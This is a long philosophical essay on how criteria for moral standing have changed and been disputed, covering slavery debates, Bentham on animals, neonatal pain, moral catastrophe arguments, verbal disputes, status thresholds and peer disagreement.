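*The Aristotelian Concept of the Natural Slave in the Spanish Americas* presents him as rejecting Aristotle's concept altogether. That seems too strong, because in the same work he accepts that some barbarians lack the reasoning needed for self-government. The passages are consistent if he kept Aristotle's category but denied that others have a right to conquer the people in it. On that reading, most of the dispute was about how to apply the criterion, and one argument was about what others may do to people who fail it.

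The panel declared no winner. The indigenous peoples had already been classed as free under Spanish law since 1542, but this did nothing for the enslaved Africans who, as Columbia College notes, were arriving in the same colonies.

### Bentham's footnote

Bentham's remark about suffering ends a short argument in a footnote. He asks what could justify drawing the line between humans and other animals, and considers reason and speech. A grown horse or dog, he says, is more rational and easier to communicate with than a month-old baby. This is an objection to how people apply the criterion of reason, since anyone who relied on it alone would have to protect the horse before the baby.

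Then he asks what difference it would make if the horse were less rational, and here he drops rationality as the criterion. Most of his readers already knew that a whipped horse suffers, so they didn't need to learn any new fact about horses. The exceptions were followers of Descartes who thought of animals as machines. Someone who grants that horses can't reason but still objects to whipping them for fun has changed the criterion.

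Bentham's footnote shows only his own view, but wider opinion followed to some extent, and in 1822 the British Parliament made cruelty to cattle an offence. The change was also smaller than it may look, because Bentham gave animals standing but much weaker protection against being killed than humans have. He saw nothing wrong with killing them for food, since he believed they do not dread their deaths in advance as we do.

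### Surgery on newborns

Until the 1980s, surgeons frequently operated on infants who had been given drugs to paralyse them but none to relieve pain. Medical writers explain this differently. According to *The fetal pain paradox*, researchers studying the developing nervous system had concluded that newborns lacked the brain structures and connections that pain requires, so clinicians discounted the visible signs of pain. *Changes in Physicians' Perceptions and Practices on Neonatal Pain Management* also describes this as the prevailing belief into the early 1990s. But *Fetal Pain*, a narrative review, attributes the practice to worries about the risks of opiates rather than to evidence that babies felt nothing. Both reasons may have contributed, and *Effectiveness of Non-Pharmacological Methods, Such as Breastfeeding, to Mitigate Pain* includes both in its history.

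In 1987 the physicians Anand and Hickey published research showing that newborns have large stress responses to painful procedures, and that adequate anaesthesia was associated with fewer complications and deaths. Medical practice then changed slowly.

On either explanation, no one adopted a new criterion. If newborns had felt nothing, we would agree that there was no reason to give them a dangerous painkiller. Doctors who worried only about the danger had to learn that leaving the pain untreated was worse, but they didn't have to change their minds about sentience.

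The doctors who relied on brain anatomy made a mistake about indicators. They let a theory about which structures pain requires override behaviour in babies that any parent would have recognised as a sign of pain. Henry Shevlin reasons similarly about his deep-sea slug, whose lack of a central nervous system is supposed to outweigh its pain behaviour, though the cases aren't equal because a baby has far more of a nervous system than the slug.

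In 1848 the American Medical Association stated that newborns can't remember a painful stimulus, which hints at a different kind of error. If a doctor concluded that a pain matters less because the patient will forget it, his mistake was moral rather than factual.

### Living things

When Goodpaster argued in 1978 that trees deserve moral consideration, people already knew that trees are alive. Five years earlier, the philosopher Richard Routley had imagined the last man on earth, who spends his final days destroying every living thing he can. No other person will ever be worse off for it, but many readers think he acts wrongly. They could be objecting to the suffering of animals. But readers who would still object, for the plants' own sake, if he destroyed only plants are using a criterion wider than sentience.

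The facts about plants that these readers rely on were available to Aristotle, who thought that plants exist for the sake of animals, so this is as clear a change of criterion as any. But the change has been limited. Most people who want to protect a forest can give reasons that concern humans or animals, and better knowledge of ecology has strengthened those reasons without giving the trees any standing of their own.

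### The pessimistic induction

Philosophers of science sometimes argue that since most successful theories of the past turned out to be false, present ones probably will too. They call this the pessimistic induction. A moral version goes like this:

1. Most past societies accepted criteria that wrongly excluded some beings.
2. We are not much better placed than they were to notice such a mistake.
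3. So the criteria we accept probably wrongly exclude some beings too.

Williams (2015) gives a closely related argument in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*. He calls wrongdoing a moral catastrophe if it is serious (closer to death or slavery than to insult), on a large scale, and the responsibility of many members of a society. He thinks almost every past society was guilty of one, and that many of the people involved sincerely believed they were behaving well. The Romans had made real progress by giving up human sacrifice, and congratulated themselves on it, but they still owned slaves and crucified people and could not see how much progress was left to make.

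Williams sees no reason to think that his generation is the first to get everything right. He argues that the first generation to do so will probably have parents who got nearly everything right, but his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted. He admits that he is not a historian and that his claim about how often wrongdoers were sincere is largely an impression.

But his conclusion is about practices, while the induction above is about criteria. He says it doesn't matter to him whether a mistake was moral or factual. Someone who supports genocide because of a false theory of just punishment and someone who supports it because of a false conspiracy theory are taking part in the same catastrophe. That is reasonable for his purposes, but it means that one can't use his history as evidence against criteria. Newborn surgery would be a good example for him, but it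 doesn't support the first premise. The wars and judicial torture on his list don't support it either, unless the people responsible thought that their victims had no standing, since someone can believe that a prisoner matters and torture him anyway.

Even his strangest example involves a mistake about facts. He imagines that the bundle of nerves joining the two halves of the brain does not unite them in one mind, but lets one conscious half give orders to the other, which is also conscious. The United States would then contain 300 million captives whom nobody has noticed. We already think that conscious human minds have standing, so we would have misapplied our criterion and would not need a new one.

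If we leave out the errors of fact, there is less evidence for the first premise, but there is still some. People did think that inferior reasoning could make someone property, and many thought an animal's pain was no reason to spare it.

Another objection is that we can't call these criteria mistaken without assuming that ours are right, which is what the induction gives us reason to doubt. But the conclusion doesn't depend on our being right. If our criteria are wrong, the doubt is justified. If they are right, then most earlier societies were wrong while being as confident as we are, so our confidence is poor evidence that our criteria are correct. This won't persuade a relativist, who denies that the Romans made a mistake at all, and Williams says that he is writing for fellow realists.

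The objection does support a more limited conclusion. An argument that works whichever standard is correct gives us no reason to adopt one standard over another. It also gives us no reason to include more beings, unless past mistakes all wrongly excluded beings. A society that feeds its grain to a stone idol while people starve has made the opposite mistake, because it gives moral standing to an object that has none.

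The second premise is harder to judge. In some ways we are better placed than Aristotle. Enslaved people who escaped could write books about slavery, and women could argue in print that they reasoned as well as men. A society that lets excluded people speak is likely to notice some of its errors sooner. But this doesn't help with pigs, fetuses or trees, which can't speak for themselves and are the main cases people still dispute.

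Some people recognized the historical mistakes at the time. Aristotle reports that some people thought slavery unjust, and an opponent in Sepúlveda's dialogue points out that jurists believe everyone was born free. In both cases, the majority knew that the view most people now hold had defenders. Our position therefore seems a little better than Williams suggests, since some minority may already be objecting to our worst mistakes. But this doesn't show which minority is right, because most unpopular moral views have not turned out to be correct.

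Williams has a second argument that doesn't depend on history. Suppose you are 95 per cent confident, for each of fifteen practices, that it is not catastrophically wrong. If the questions are independent, the chance that you are right about all of them is 0.95 to the fifteenth power, or about 46 per cent. You should then think it more likely than not that at least one is a catastrophe. He thinks this understates the problem, because a real list would be longer and some of the possible mistakes exclude one another.

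The result depends heavily on how the questions are related. If the fifteen possible mistakes were mutually exclusive, the chance of at least one would be 75 per cent. If they always occurred together, it would be only 5 per cent. Judgements about standing are related in both ways. One mistaken criterion could make us wrong about pigs, crabs and fish together, which lowers the chance of at least one mistake. But including too much and including too little are opposite mistakes, which raises the chance.

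Abortion is one of Williams's examples. If fetuses have the same moral standing as adults, the United States has allowed about a million killings a year. If they have none, society may be wrongly pressing many women to accept life-changing burdens. If the wrongness of killing depended on consciousness and a pig were a hundredth as conscious as a human, slaughtering a hundred million pigs a year would also be a catastrophe.

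Williams therefore has good reason to think that a society should not be very confident that its treatment of every kind of being is acceptable. He advises treating research that might expose such mistakes as urgent, and saving resources and staying flexible so that society can change course quickly. This advice makes sense for factual mistakes as well as moral ones. But none of this is a reason to think that sentience, or any other candidate, is the wrong criterion.

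### Criteria and the people who set them

Perhaps the people who set the criteria had something to gain from them. In 1972 Christopher Stone, an American legal scholar, proposed that forests and rivers should be able to sue through guardians. He observed that a proposal to give rights to something new always sounds odd at first, partly because those who already have rights see that thing as theirs to use. Gunkel, in *The Rights of Machines*, makes a similar complaint about using humanity as the criterion. It excludes machines, but people have also used it against one another by classing slaves, women, children and foreigners as less than human.

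This argument against the criteria depends on two claims. The first is that the people who set a criterion benefited from excluding others. The second is that they accepted it because of that benefit rather than for any good reason.

The slavery cases support the first step well. Aristotle remarks that men who can afford stewards to manage their slaves are free to spend their time on philosophy or politics. Sepúlveda relied on the historian Oviedo, whom Las Casas accused of being one of the plunderers. Glanville and colleagues point out that Oviedo had served as an official assayer of gold. The step fails for newborn surgery, because surgeons gained nothing from a baby's pain. It also doesn't fit Bentham, who belonged to the species that benefited from using horses.

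The second step doesn't follow from the first. Quarry owners benefit from the belief that stones have no moral standing, and the belief is still true. To show that interest sustains a belief, it helps to show that the belief would survive evidence against it. Sepúlveda comes close to showing this about himself. He called the Mexicans servile because they had cities, but he would have called them savages if they had had none. He also dismissed their craftsmanship because birds and spiders build clever things too. Hardly anything the Mexicans could have done would have counted in their favour with him. Most of the doctors, by contrast, changed their practice once they had seen evidence that treating pain helped babies.

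Critics can also use a criterion against the people it once served. Las Casas took his distinction between kinds of barbarian from Aristotle and used it to argue against the conquest. In 1792 Mary Wollstonecraft argued that women are as capable of reason as men and so have the same rights, although men had used the standard of reason to exclude them. If that standard were only a tool of those in power, it would be surprising that it worked so well for their critics.

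The history still gives us a reason to distrust particular judgements. Someone who eats pork but would never eat a dog may say that dogs are too intelligent to eat. If he hears that pigs are at least as intelligent and replies that intelligence isn't what matters, he is doing what Sepúlveda did. His reply shows that his reason was an excuse, but it doesn't show that pigs have full moral status. Thomas Birch went much further and called for an end to the search for a criterion, but that conclusion would not follow even if every past criterion had been an excuse.

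### The expanding circle

Others find the same history encouraging. Singer's book *The Expanding Circle* opens with a passage from the Victorian historian W. E. H. Lecky, who thought that benevolence at first covers only the family, then spreads to a class, a nation, a coalition of nations, all humanity, and finally animals. Bentham had already noted that the French recognised that black skin is no reason to leave someone to a tormentor, and he hoped that people would one day recognise that the number of an animal's legs is no reason either.

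A trend alone would prove little, so Singer also explains it. Evolution made people favour relatives and those likely to return a favour. But once they had to justify themselves to other members of a group, they needed reasons the others could accept, and such reasons are hard to keep from applying to outsiders. If reasoning drives the expansion, later views are more likely to be correct than earlier ones.

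Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell make a related case, which Sauer (2019) summarises in *Butchering Benevolence*. The usual evolutionary explanations can account for concern for useful partners, but apparently not for beings who can offer nothing in return. They conclude that our inherited psychology doesn't limit moral inclusion as tightly as some pessimists believe. They also think societies can keep what they have gained under favourable social and economic conditions.

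This leaves open how much of the change is due to good reasoning. Prosperity may help people think clearly about animals because they depend on them less. It may also just let people care about animals without giving up much. In either case, the gains could disappear if conditions got worse, so a trend over a few prosperous centuries is no guarantee that it will continue.

Gwern challenges the trend itself. The Greeks consulted oracles on matters of state, gave treasure to temples and respected the possessions of the gods. Herodotus reports that the god Pan complained to a messenger that Athens was neglecting him, and that the Athenians made amends. Almost nobody now gives Pan any consideration. Snakes once held sacred are now treated as ordinary animals, and medieval courts tried rats and insects, which no modern court would do. *the moral circle is not a circle* adds the example of our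 ancestors, whose wills we sometimes disregard and whose graves we sometimes dig up.

The natural reply, like Lewis's about witches, is that we disregard Pan's interests only because we don't believe he exists. Gwern suspects that this reply makes the widening trend true by definition, because each widening is then counted as moral progress and each narrowing as a correction of fact. He also points out that most people still believe in some god but give its wishes far less weight than their ancestors did.

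The fair response to this complaint is to remove changes that depended on questions of fact from both lists. That removes disbelief in Pan from the narrowings, but it also removes newborn surgery and much of the Valladolid dispute from the widenings. Some narrowings remain. Our ancestors did exist, and people who ignore a dead man's wishes usually know what he wanted. Sacred groves exist too, but their loss of standing counts as a narrowing only if people honoured the place itself and not a spirit they thought lived there. The remaining record is shorter and more mixed, with animals gaining standing while the dead and perhaps some places lost it.

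The picture of a circle also leaves out changes in how much a being counts. *Beyond the Expanding Circle* points out that people usually gave women's interests less weight rather than treating women as having no standing at all, like rocks. People have even treated some beings, such as swarms of insects or enemy soldiers, as if destroying them were good in itself.

People in many countries say that animal suffering matters, but they also buy meat from factory farms that treat animals worse than farms did two centuries ago. *the moral circle is not a circle* argues that factory farming probably didn't shrink the circle of moral concern, because farm animals were already well outside it. That may be right about what people care about, but the change in how they treat animals looks less like progress.

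Some vegetarians conclude from the trend that we should adopt now the views our descendants will hold. Gwern finds it odd that anyone could predict moral progress without already having made it. If you knew a coin would land tails, you wouldn't keep betting on heads. A forecast that future people will refuse to eat animals is a reason to agree with them only if we expect them to have better reasons than ours. If we know those reasons, we can assess them now without the forecast.

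Some changes count as progress without begging the question, because they correct people by standards they already held. Sepúlveda accepted that a war against a civilised and humane people who worshipped the true God would seem unjust, even if they had never heard of the Gospels. He could therefore have learned from the missionaries that he was wrong about how civilised the Indians were, though they might not have changed his mind about religion. Bentham's comparison of the horse and the baby works similarly against anyone who protects babies but says that moral standing depends on reason.

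Extending standing to plants is different, because people who think only sentient beings matter can consistently leave trees out. Goodpaster needs to persuade them that being alive matters in itself. He can't do that by pointing out that slaves and animals were once left out too, since the same argument would apply to stones.

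## Whether the dispute concerns a fact, a word or an indeterminate matter

Goodpaster and Singer could agree about everything that happens inside a tree and still disagree about whether it has moral standing. There may be a fact about the tree's standing that one of them has missed, in which case they should keep looking. They may instead mean different things by "moral standing", in which case they should say what they mean before arguing further. Or the matter may be indeterminate, in which case more argument won't uncover an answer and people will have to choose one. Different parts of the dispute may need different explanations.

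### Realism and the argument from disagreement

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. A realist about moral standing thinks that a whole society could be wrong about whether crabs have it.

J. L. Mackie, in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), argued that moral disagreement counts against realism. Scientists usually disagree because they draw speculative conclusions from inadequate evidence, but Mackie thought that moral codes differ because people live differently. He held that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the other way round. If moral beliefs follow ways of life, we can explain them without supposing that some people perceive moral facts that others miss. On this explanation, people who live by herding will tend to think that cattle exist for human use, and they need not have overlooked any fact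 about cattle.

Derek Parfit gave realists a hopeful reply at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He said that religious belief had held back free moral reasoning for most of history, and that large numbers of people had studied non-religious ethics systematically only since about 1960. He thought it was too early to say whether they would come to agree, as mathematicians do. The search for a criterion of standing is even younger if we date it from Goodpaster's 1978 article.

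But a subject's youth is a reason to expect agreement only if something leads the people who study it to converge, as shared standards of proof do in mathematics. Ruth and Omar revised the same four claims by the same method, but reached opposite conclusions because they began with different degrees of confidence. They might still disagree after another century of careful revision. Parfit later argued that the best versions of three rival moral theories, including Kant's, support the same principles. Even if he is right, people who accept those principles may still disagree about whether they protect pigs.

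Mackie's explanation does not easily account for people whose criteria departed from their way of life. Bentham thought that the suffering of horses mattered, even though his society depended on them. But a few dissenters don't refute a claim about what most people believe, and concern for animals did spread as people came to depend on them less.

Mackie concluded that ordinary moral claims are false because they are meant to describe objective values, which don't exist. This doesn't help either side of the dispute about crabs, because it makes both "the crab has moral standing" and "the baby has moral standing" false. He thought that people have to make a morality because there is none to discover, so they would have to ask which criterion to adopt rather than which is correct.

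### Could everyone be wrong about the robot gardener?

Torrance (2013), in *Artificial Consciousness and Artificial Ethics*, compares realism with the view that society confers standing. He imagines a household robot that gardens. Its owner treats it badly whenever it weeds poorly, and it then behaves convincingly as if in distress. One can ask whether the robot really feels distress, and whether it is really all right to treat it that way.

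Torrance defends realism about both questions. All the owners of such robots might believe that their machines suffer, when the machines suffer only in the sense that a mower "suffers" from the wrong fuel. Or everyone might deny that the robots suffer and be wrong. He allows that finding answers nobody could dispute may be impossible, even in principle.

Torrance calls the opposing view social-relationism and attributes versions of it to Coeckelbergh and Gunkel. On this view, neither question has a correct answer beyond whatever emerges as people's attitudes to robots develop. If so, agreement is the only way to settle a being's standing. Torrance notes that one can also be a realist about the robot's distress but not about the ethics.

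Social-relationism gives an odd description of dissenters. Las Casas argued that nobody may make war on people for being slow to understand, when many educated Spaniards thought otherwise. If the correct answer is only what a society comes to accept, he was not yet right. A relationist can say he was trying to change the attitudes from which an answer would emerge, but Las Casas thought his opponents were already mistaken. Realism fits his way of arguing better. As Mackie would accept, this is evidence about what people mean when they argue about standing, but it doesn't show that there is a fact for them to be right about.

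### Chalmers's test for verbal disputes

William James described a group of people arguing about whether a man goes round a squirrel when he walks round a tree and the squirrel moves around the trunk to keep the tree between them. He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Once the group distinguishes these two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

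Chalmers (2011), in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means. His test is to ban the expression and its synonyms, then ask the parties to restate their disagreement. If they can state a real disagreement that was part of the original one, the original was not wholly verbal. For example, people who disagree about whether O. J. Simpson is a murderer can still disagree about whether he slashed his ex-wife's neck, whereas people who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may have no disagreement left about Pluto.

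Suppose that Nora thinks sentience is the criterion of moral standing and Karl thinks it is rational agency. Nora says that a pig has standing, and that Artemis, Mogensen's reflective being without feelings, does not. Karl says the reverse. To test their quarrel we have to ban "moral standing", "moral status" and "matters for its own sake", or they will repeat it in other words. They might then restate it using these claims about a being:

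- Its *welfare counts*: if something would be bad for it, that fact gives everyone a reason not to do it.
- Its *choices call for respect*: others have a reason not to override them, even when overriding them would do it no harm.
- It is an *equal member of society*: it is entitled to that society's protection and services on the same terms as other members.

Karl may now say he never denied that a pig's pain is a reason not to kick it, and meant only that nobody needs a pig's consent. Nora may say she never denied that it is wrong to push Artemis around, and meant only that nothing can be bad for Artemis. If so, they agree about both beings and can stop arguing. The pig and Artemis both have moral standing, defined as mattering for one's own sake, and Karl and Nora were each using the phrase for only part of what it covers.

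But Karl may be a strict Kantian who thinks that a pig's pain is never in itself a reason to do anything, although cruelty to pigs is bad for people's characters. Nora may be a utilitarian who thinks that overriding someone's choices is wrong only when it makes somebody worse off. They then disagree about whether a pig's welfare counts and whether Artemis's choices call for respect, which affects how they may act. If the last woman on earth found a pig in her way, Nora would say that its pain was a reason not to kick it, while Karl could object only to what the kick would do to the woman's character. As Chalmers points out, whether a dispute is verbal depends on who is having it, so some philosophers who argue over "sentience or rational agency?" can be disagreeing only about words even though others have a serious moral disagreement.

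Separating out the claim about membership removes some further confusion. A tourist's pain counts and her choices call for respect, but she has no claim to a pension from the country she is visiting. A baby is an equal member of her society long before she can make the kind of choice Karl has in mind. Someone who says that a severely impaired man has a standing that no pig has may mean that he is a member of our society, with the same claim to a doctor and a home as anyone else, and Nora may never have denied that.

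This leaves the argument from marginal cases unanswered. Membership of a society, like Scanlon's tie of birth, gives outsiders no reason to spare the man, so Nora and Karl still need to find out what protects him from the experiments people do on pigs.

### Where the test runs out

Perhaps Nora and Karl's remaining disagreement is also verbal, and is about what "reason" means. If we ban "reason", they can restate the disagreement using "ought", or "wrong" if we ban "ought" too. But once we ban every moral word, they can't state any disagreement, because they agree about what the pig feels and what people do to it.

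In the "planet" case, the fact that the parties had nothing left to say was a sign that their dispute was verbal. Chalmers thinks that moral disputes are different. When a Kantian and a consequentialist disagree about what people ought to do, they seem to him to have reached "bedrock", a substantive dispute about a concept so basic that no other words can make it clearer. The test can't establish this, because the parties run out of things to say in both cases. One has to decide on other grounds whether they have stopped disagreeing or still disagree but have no other words to explain how. In Nora and Karl's case, one reason to think they still disagree is that they would still act differently.

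He thinks the same may happen with consciousness. Two people might agree on everything a mouse does and everything that happens in its brain, and still disagree about whether it has experiences. Daniel Dennett, by contrast, argued that once we know how a creature discriminates, reports and reacts, no further question remains. If Dennett is right, some disputes about whether crabs are sentient, and not only disputes about whether sentience matters, are partly about words.

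An anti-realist can accept all this. Two cooks who disagree about whether to stun a crab are not confused about language, even if there is no moral fact to discover.

### Proposals to abandon the concept

Perhaps people should stop using the phrase "moral standing" if they understand one another better without it. Philosophers had earlier made a similar complaint about "person". Sapontzis (1981) objected that the word conflates a moral concept, used to assign rights, duties and respect, with a metaphysical one. Beauchamp (1999), in *The Failure of Theories of Personhood*, argued that a being can be a person in the metaphysical sense without thereby having moral standing, and that no set of cognitive properties confers it. He was criticizing theories of personhood, though, and kept using the phrase "moral standing".

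Sachs (2011), in *The Status of Moral Status*, recommends giving up talk of moral status. He considers three views of such talk: that it states no further fact about a being, that it does state one, and that it expresses an attitude. In each case he concludes that other words would convey the same thing more clearly. For example, if "the crab has moral status" only means that we have obligations to the crab, as it might on the first view, it can't also explain why we have them.

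Horta (2017), in *Why the Concept of Moral Status Should be Abandoned*, objects to several uses of the term "moral status". Some philosophers identify a being's status with its interest in staying alive or its capacity for well-being, which Horta thinks makes status an arbitrary and irrelevant criterion. Others use the term to mean only that a being deserves consideration, in which case he thinks it adds nothing. He objects mainly to using it to justify giving unequal weight to equal interests.

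Suppose someone says that a woman's headache matters more than a dog's equally bad one because the capacity for abstract thought is so valuable. Horta replies that exercising that capacity should then take priority over our own well-being. On that view, the woman ought to spend her evenings on logic problems that bore her rather than on dinners with friends. Almost nobody believes this, even among people who rank humans above dogs. A defender could answer that a capacity may raise someone's status without obliging her to use it, but would then have to explain where the capacity's special value lies.

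Horta also warns of "status monsters", beings with capacities so far above ours that their interests would outweigh those of everyone else combined. Lovering used his quasigod against Warren's claim that status has a maximum, so a philosopher who avoids one of these objections is likely to face the other.

Two replies to such critics appear in *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021). David DeGrazia thinks the term is convenient shorthand, especially for generalising about obligations and interests. The other reply is that the term links a being's non-moral properties to the obligations we have to it, and does so better than "interests" and "obligations" do. People are asking about this link when they ask whether crabs matter *because* they feel pain.

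Timmer (2023), in *On the Idea of Degrees of Moral Status*, keeps the concept but shows that a lower status can mean weaker reasons or fewer of them. These don't always go together, since a being with many weak protections may rank below one with a few strong ones. Two people who both say "the river has a lower status than the child" may therefore disagree about what anyone owes to the river.

There is a good case for using the term "moral status" less, but abandoning it would not end the dispute about criteria. If philosophers followed Horta and asked only whose interests deserve consideration, Goodpaster would still say that a tree's need for water counts, and Singer would still say that a tree has no interests in the relevant sense. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* makes the same point about degrees. Anyone who thinks that a being must have enough of some property before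 we owe it anything has to say how much is enough, whether or not they call the result moral status.

### The arbitrariness objection

Suppose philosophers agreed that sentience confers standing, and biologists could score animals from 0 to 100 for how much they are able to feel. If the line for standing were set at 20, a crab that scored 20 would have standing but a shrimp that scored 19 would not, so nobody would need to consider the shrimp's pain before boiling it alive. Yet a one-point difference doesn't change an animal's standing anywhere else on the scale, and it is hard to see why it should between 19 and 20. Moving the line to 15 or 25 would not help, because the same objection would apply there.

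*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* states the arbitrariness objection in general terms: a threshold implies that some degree of a property confers standing while a very slightly lower degree does not, and nobody can give a reason for the difference. The objection applies even when everyone agrees about which property matters.

The usual answer is that the threshold is vague, not arbitrary. No exact height makes a man tall, but some men are clearly tall and others clearly are not. A voting age of 3 is obviously too low and one of 30 too high, and we can narrow the range to between 16 and 21 before we have to pick a number. Similarly, animals that score under 10 might clearly lack standing, those that score over 30 might clearly have it, and for those in between there might be no fact of the matter.

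*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* offers two responses. The first is that the vague range has edges of its own. If an animal that scores 10 is a borderline case and one that scores 9 is not, the original question arises again at 9. This response seems to prove too much, since one could object to "tall" in the same way. Philosophers who study vagueness often say that the edges of a vague range are vague too.

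The other response is stronger. We accept vagueness when little depends on it, as when parents tell a child to come in when it gets dark. But a great deal depends on where we put the threshold if it separates animals we may boil alive without concern from animals we may not, and the need to draw a line somewhere is a poor justification for boiling shrimp alive.

### Any degree at all

One solution is to count any amount of the relevant property as enough. Kagan holds that a being with any autonomy at all has some protection, and that beings with more autonomy have stronger rights. A similar view of sentience would give standing to every animal that scores above zero, including the shrimp.

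*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* answers that the same problem arises for the abilities autonomy depends on, such as memory and comparing options. These also come in degrees, so one must say how much of each is enough for the smallest amount of autonomy. Physics explains why water freezes at a certain temperature, but nothing comparable explains where autonomy begins.

This is more convincing about autonomy than about sentience. The same paper concedes in a footnote that some very basic property, such as consciousness, may "click" into place when simpler ones combine in the right way. If there is a real difference between feeling a little and feeling nothing, a line drawn there has a justification that a line at 20 lacks, even if we can't tell which animals are on which side. But if experience fades gradually until it is no longer clear that there is any, Nora faces the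 same problem as Karl.

Anyone who holds an any-degree view must also say whether status keeps rising with autonomy. If it does, people who are more autonomous than their neighbours have a higher status, which few will accept. If everyone with any autonomy has equal status, an adult human has, surprisingly, the same status as a creature imagined by Richard Arneson. The creature's only goal is lunch, which it sets itself once a decade, three times in its life.

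### A smaller jump at the threshold

The paper itself proposes keeping thresholds, admitting that they are arbitrary, and making less depend on them. It calls this the *moderate discontinuity view*. Beings just above a threshold may have somewhat higher status than beings just below it, but not much higher. If two beings on opposite sides differ greatly in status, the difference must come mainly from how far each is from the threshold.

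In its example, personhood begins at 5 on a scale of some property that confers status. A dolphin has the property to degree 4, a three-year-old child to degree 6 and an ordinary adult to degree 10. The table shows the status of each, which determines how much a given harm to that being counts. The dolphin's 4 and the child's 10 in the top row come from the paper, and the numbers in the other rows were chosen to fit its description.

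| View | Dolphin (4) | Child (6) | Adult (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong discontinuity, persons equal | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Moderate discontinuity, persons equal | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Moderate discontinuity, persons unequal | 4 | 6 | 10 |

On the strong view, a harm to the child counts two and a half times as much as the same harm to the dolphin. Yet nobody can say why the threshold is 5 rather than 4, and a threshold of 4 would have made the dolphin the child's equal. Either moderate view reduces the ratio to one and a half. But we then have to choose between keeping the adult's interests far above the dolphin's, which puts them well above the child's too, and keeping the adult and the child equal, which brings both close to the dolphin.

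The paper concludes that one can't consistently believe both that all persons are equal and that all of them are far superior to other animals. It says we should give up the second belief, since hardly anyone will give up the first. Harming dolphins for entertainment, or for modest medical improvements, would then be very hard to justify.

Someone as confident as Ruth that all humans far outrank animals could instead start from that belief and conclude that a large jump must be acceptable. Such people were already giving up the claim that status depends on individual capacities, so the arbitrariness objection has less force against them.

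A realist may also question the step from our having no reason to put the threshold at 5 to a conclusion about how much dolphins matter. Timothy Williamson holds that even "tall" has a sharp boundary, which nobody can know. If the threshold for personhood were like that, we would be unable to justify it only because of our ignorance, and we could respond with caution without changing the size of the jump. The moderate view needs the stronger claim that no such reason exists, even a hidden one. That is plausible, since it is hard to imagine what could make 5 the right number, but it is a claim about moral reality and not only about what philosophers have managed to justify.

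*Degrees of Moral Status* goes further and argues that no property raises the moral status of a being that already has it. If so, there are no higher tiers of status, and the only line to justify is the one between beings that matter morally and beings that don't.

### Indeterminacy about which property counts

A vague threshold leaves the standing of most beings determinate. If sentience is the agreed property and its boundary is vague among shellfish, pigs still have standing and bricks still lack it. Kagan's non-conscious robots have plenty of agency and no sentience, so they are not borderline cases of either property. If their standing is indeterminate, that is because nothing determines which of the two properties confers standing. This kind of indeterminacy would affect whole classes of beings, including their most typical members. If it were indeterminate whether life confers standing,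 for example, the standing of every oak would be indeterminate.

Philosophers often treat vague words by considering all the acceptable ways of making them precise. A man is definitely tall if he is tall on all of them. We can treat criteria for moral standing similarly. If the acceptable criteria are sentience, consciousness and simple agency, a pig definitely has standing because it meets all of them, and an oak definitely lacks it because it meets none. Kagan's robot meets only one, so its standing is indeterminate.

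But Goodpaster would object that life is missing from the list. If we add it, the oak becomes an indeterminate case, and Kagan's robot, which isn't alive, remains one. If we add rational agency, the pig becomes indeterminate as well, and Singer will say that we have included a criterion that is wrong. Timmer shows how easy it is to construct further conditions. A river might have standing because it meets the condition of having either sophisticated cognitive capacities or both a natural origin and a place in an indigenous tradition. Being able to state such a condition doesn't make it acceptable, and people who disagree about which property confers standing will disagree about which conditions belong on the list.

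This kind of indeterminacy is hard to tell from an undiscovered fact, since either could produce a long disagreement among well-informed people. People who know a man's exact height seldom insist that he is tall when others hesitate, but Singer and Goodpaster do insist on their answers about the tree. This suggests that they don't regard it as a borderline case, though they could both be wrong. A cook who became convinced that a crab's standing was indeterminate would still have to decide whether to stun it, but would no longer have a reason to wait for better arguments or experiments.

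## How much disagreement should lower confidence in a criterion

If there is a fact about whether trees have moral standing, either Singer or Goodpaster is wrong. Both are able philosophers, and neither persuaded the other. Each might therefore wonder whether he made the mistake, even if he can answer every argument he has heard. Epistemologists disagree about how much this should lower his confidence.

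### What makes someone a peer

Philosophers writing about disagreement mostly discuss disagreements between *epistemic peers*. Kelly (2006) uses the term for people who are equals in intelligence, honesty, thoroughness and similar virtues, and who have met the same evidence and arguments. Matheson, in *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, defines peers as people in an equally good epistemic position on a question, who are therefore equally likely to be right about it. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defines whom you *count* as a peer. You count a friend as your peer about a claim if you think that, if the two of you disagreed about it, you would be equally likely to be mistaken.

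Someone can be a peer under one of these definitions but not the other. Nora might think sentience is the criterion of moral standing, while Karl thinks it is rational agency. She may admit that he is as clever, careful and well read as she is, which makes him her peer in Kelly's sense. But if she expects him to be the one who is wrong whenever they disagree about animals, she doesn't count him as a peer in Elga's sense.

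### Meeting halfway

Suppose for now that Nora does count Karl as a peer. Her credence in the sentience criterion is 0.8 and his is 0.3. On the *conciliatory view*, each should move a long way towards the other. Elga defends a strict version, the *equal weight view*, on which Nora should give Karl's opinion as much weight as her own. The simplest way to do this is to average the two numbers, which gives (0.8 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.55. Nora would then only slightly favour a criterion she had been fairly sure of.

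Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, uses the example of a restaurant bill to argue for conciliation. Two friends work out their equal shares in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right about equally often. Neither is tired or drunk. Christensen thinks the first friend should now be roughly as confident in $45 as in $43. The first friend can't say that the other must be wrong because the answer is $43, since that is the calculation in dispute. He also can't rely on his reasoning feeling convincing, because he knew beforehand that it would feel convincing in any disagreement they had.

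Christensen's general rule, drawn from such cases, is that we should look for an explanation of the disagreement that doesn't rely on our own reasoning about the disputed question. If a mistake of ours would explain the disagreement just as well as a mistake of the other person's, we should move towards their opinion.

Elga argues that refusing to give a peer's judgment equal weight has an absurd result. Suppose that whenever Nora disagreed with Karl, her peer, she could reasonably be 70 per cent confident that he had made the mistake. After a hundred disagreements, she would expect to have been right in about seventy and would conclude that she was the better judge, even though nobody had checked any of the answers.

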